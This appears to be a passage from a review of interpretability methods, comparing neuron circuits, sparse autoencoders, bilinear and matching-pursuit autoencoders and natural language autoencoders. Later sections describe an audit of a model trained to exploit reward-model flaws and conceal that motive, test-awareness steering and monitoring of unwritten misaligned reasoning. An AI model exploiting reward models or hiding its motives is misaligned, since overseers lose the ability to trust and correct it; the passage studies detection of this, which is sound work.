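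Comparing circuits, which are small sets of units that account for a model's behaviour on one task, gives firmer evidence. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that choose the right verb form, as in "the parents are". They kept the units in a circuit, set all the others to their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They also did the reverse, to check that removing the circuit destroyed the preference.

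About 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, and the neuron circuits were as small as those built from SAE latents. If anything, the comparison favoured the SAEs, because their circuits could include the reconstruction error as one unit. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse because they used the entries of an MLP's output vector, where the neurons' contributions are mixed together. Using the neurons themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating each unit's influence closed the remaining gap with SAE latents.

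At least for a simple grammatical task, this overturns one argument for SAEs, that they are needed to find small circuits. Both sets of units may describe the same computation well, so it doesn't show that SAE latents are wrong.

An older result favours SAEs. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs found curve detectors that filled gaps in the set researchers had already seen in single neurons. The SAEs also separated some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. However, curve orientation varies continuously, and SAEs tend to divide a continuous variable among many separate detectors. An SAE might therefore produce a detector for an orientation between those of two neurons even if the network has no separate unit for it. Checking whether later layers respond to that orientation in particular would help distinguish the two cases.

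### Looking for quadratic shapes

Neurons don't tell us whether a concept that spans many of them forms a curve. Bilinear autoencoders can look for some curves directly. In the version that Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, describe, each latent multiplies two projections of the activation:

fⱼ(x) = (lⱼ · x)(rⱼ · x)

Here lⱼ and rⱼ are learned directions. The decoder is a linear map that rebuilds the table of all products xᵢxₖ between pairs of entries in x, rather than x itself. The method therefore still looks for directions, but in the space of products, where a direction can correspond to a curved shape in the original space.

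For example, suppose one latent computes x₁² and another computes x₂². Their sum is 1 everywhere on the circle of radius 1 around the origin, 0 at the origin, and 4 on the circle of radius 2. The sum of two latents therefore identifies the whole circle of radius 1, which an ordinary SAE may use dozens of latents to cover.

The sparsity assumption also differs. An ordinary SAE's penalty favours few active latents on each input. Dooms and Gauderis's optional penalty is computed separately for each latent across a whole batch of tokens, and favours latents whose activity is concentrated on a few of those tokens. It doesn't depend on the overall size of the activity, so training can't lower it just by shrinking every value.

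Dooms and Gauderis found both curved and linear structure. The first digits of years formed an off-centre circle, and different senses of "new" formed a triangle. Subordinating conjunctions and negated verbs looked linear. These linear cases are more informative than a linear feature from an SAE, because the quadratic method used here could have returned a curve. However, they are only a few examples, and the method can still miss or break up more complicated shapes.

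The method also has a bias that an SAE doesn't have. Reversing the sign of x leaves every product unchanged, so no latent or combination of latents can distinguish an activation from its opposite. On a ring centred at zero, the method couldn't distinguish each point from the one across from it. An off-centre ring, like the one for years, mostly avoids this problem.

### Choosing latents one at a time

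Matching-pursuit SAEs keep the linear decoder but replace the one-pass encoder with a step-by-step search, which changes the code they find even with the same dictionary. On SynthSAEBench, they had the best reconstruction of the SAE types tested but learned poor features.

The activation (2.6, 0.8) matches the earlier directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) with scores of 2.6, 0.8 and 2.2, so the method selects the first direction and subtracts (2.6, 0). It then selects the second for the remaining (0, 0.8). For the same activation, the penalty on summed strengths favoured the first and third directions. The two designs would therefore yield different concepts, even though both would reconstruct the activation perfectly.

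Matching pursuit removes one limit of the ordinary encoder. A single ReLU layer can't assign the best codes to all four of the points (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0.6, 0.8), but matching pursuit can. However, it never revises an early choice, and it can still favor absorption. For example, if only one step is allowed, a dictionary with a combined "animal and dog" direction reconstructs dogs exactly, while the true dictionary leaves an error of 1.

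If a matching-pursuit SAE and an ordinary one find the same latent, that suggests the latent doesn't depend on the encoder. But it is almost no evidence about whether the concept is a direction, because both decoders assume that it is.

### Putting activations into words

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) do not use a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they are studying. The verbaliser writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small reconstruction errors, while ordinary training improves the reconstructor.

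The copies need initial training to do this. The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise passages of text. They then trained the verbaliser to produce each summary from the activation at the end of its passage, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This alone gave an explained variance of about 0.3 to 0.4, and later training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

An NLA relies on the assumption that the important content of an activation fits into fewer than 500 tokens of ordinary language, so it may lose content that is hard to describe. It doesn't require features to be directions or only a few to be present at once. The method also scales every activation to length 1, which removes length as a possible signal of intensity.

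The researchers tested the descriptions on five tasks where they could anticipate what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models studied, though sometimes only slightly. On classification, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. They point out that a language model with access to the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the scores don't show that an NLA's descriptions contain information missing from the text.

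The same problem affects the comparison between NLAs and SAEs. SAE features generally supported the NLAs' claims, but both methods pick up the theme of a passage, as a plain summary would. The agreement would be stronger evidence for the NLAs' claims if NLA descriptions matched SAE features better than summaries written from the text alone did.

### Descriptions that are plausible or useful but false

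NLAs make many false claims about the text that produced an activation, and the rate hardly changes during training. They tend to get themes right and details wrong. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more often true. Removing a true claim from a description tends to harm reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference is too noisy to be used to identify individual errors.

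Errors about the text are easy to catch by comparing the description with the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, warns that claims about the model's reasoning may contain the same kind of error and are harder to verify. It recommends confirming findings by independent methods.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee that an NLA's statements are plausible. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a later test in which researchers began training an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on implausible statements instead of sensible guesses. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary NLA, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. This result resembles that of the SAEs that reconstructed artificial data well without recovering its features. Both methods produce output in the form their designers chose, directions for SAEs and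 readable prose for NLAs, whether or not the content is right.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that the information lies in the meaning and not in the exact words. But these tests would not expose a false statement that helps reconstruction, because its meaning survives the changes. For example, if the verbaliser consistently mentioned a king whenever an activation had some unrelated property, the reconstructor could learn to use that mention.

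Other evidence suggests the descriptions do track something in the model. The researchers computed vectors from the difference between prompts that told Opus 4.6 it was being tested and matched prompts that didn't. Adding these vectors to the activations made NLA descriptions mention testing more often, and subtracting them had the opposite effect. The linear and verbal methods therefore gave consistent results for a change the researchers had made themselves.

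### Findings that other methods confirmed or changed

Other methods have supported two findings from the same Anthropic study. In one, the study used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, and concluded that a model asked for the capital of the state containing a given city first identifies the state. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons that perform this step in Llama 3.1 8B, and changed the answer by altering them. The finding therefore can't be due only to the assumption of a learned dictionary. Because the models were different, the replication supports the mechanism but doesn't validate the individual transcoder features.

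The other finding was that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. An NLA's description of Opus 4.6's activation at the end of the previous line also included "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit-related words in the description with mouse-related ones, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. At a high enough strength, this changed the ending about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house".

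SAE features have supported NLA findings too. Opus 4.6 once reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, after a rigged tool had returned 492. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. A graph of influences between SAE features supported this account, with a feature for "ends in 91" outweighing one for "ends in 92". The NLA descriptions also mentioned deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but the graph does not support that part.

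The best confirmation of NLA descriptions came from outside interpretability, in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language, which led researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They then found examples with the prompt translated into English and the response left in the original language.

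In one audit, an NLA revealed a motive that an SAE had missed. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a model's responses during training, and to hide that it was doing so. An automated investigator without access to the target's training data discovered this motive 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the motive behind them.

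The comparison wasn't equal, however. Both tools were trained on generic text, but the NLA began as a copy of the target, so it already contained what the target had learned about reward models. It may have added that knowledge to its descriptions when the activation held only something about chocolate. But NLAs trained at a later layer presumably began with the same knowledge, and their descriptions mentioned particular habits but not reward models, which counts against this explanation. Either way, the absence of an SAE feature for the motive was not evidence that the model lacked the motive.

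Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on decomposing networks into components and explaining how these interact. Over the past year, it has moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. Lindsey's reasons are practical, including the growing ability of models to solve problems without written reasoning, so the change isn't evidence that decomposition fails. An investigation of a single incident doesn't need a complete dictionary, as long as the few features it relies on are right. Researchers can check those features with interventions, or against training data, as they did with the Russian replies.
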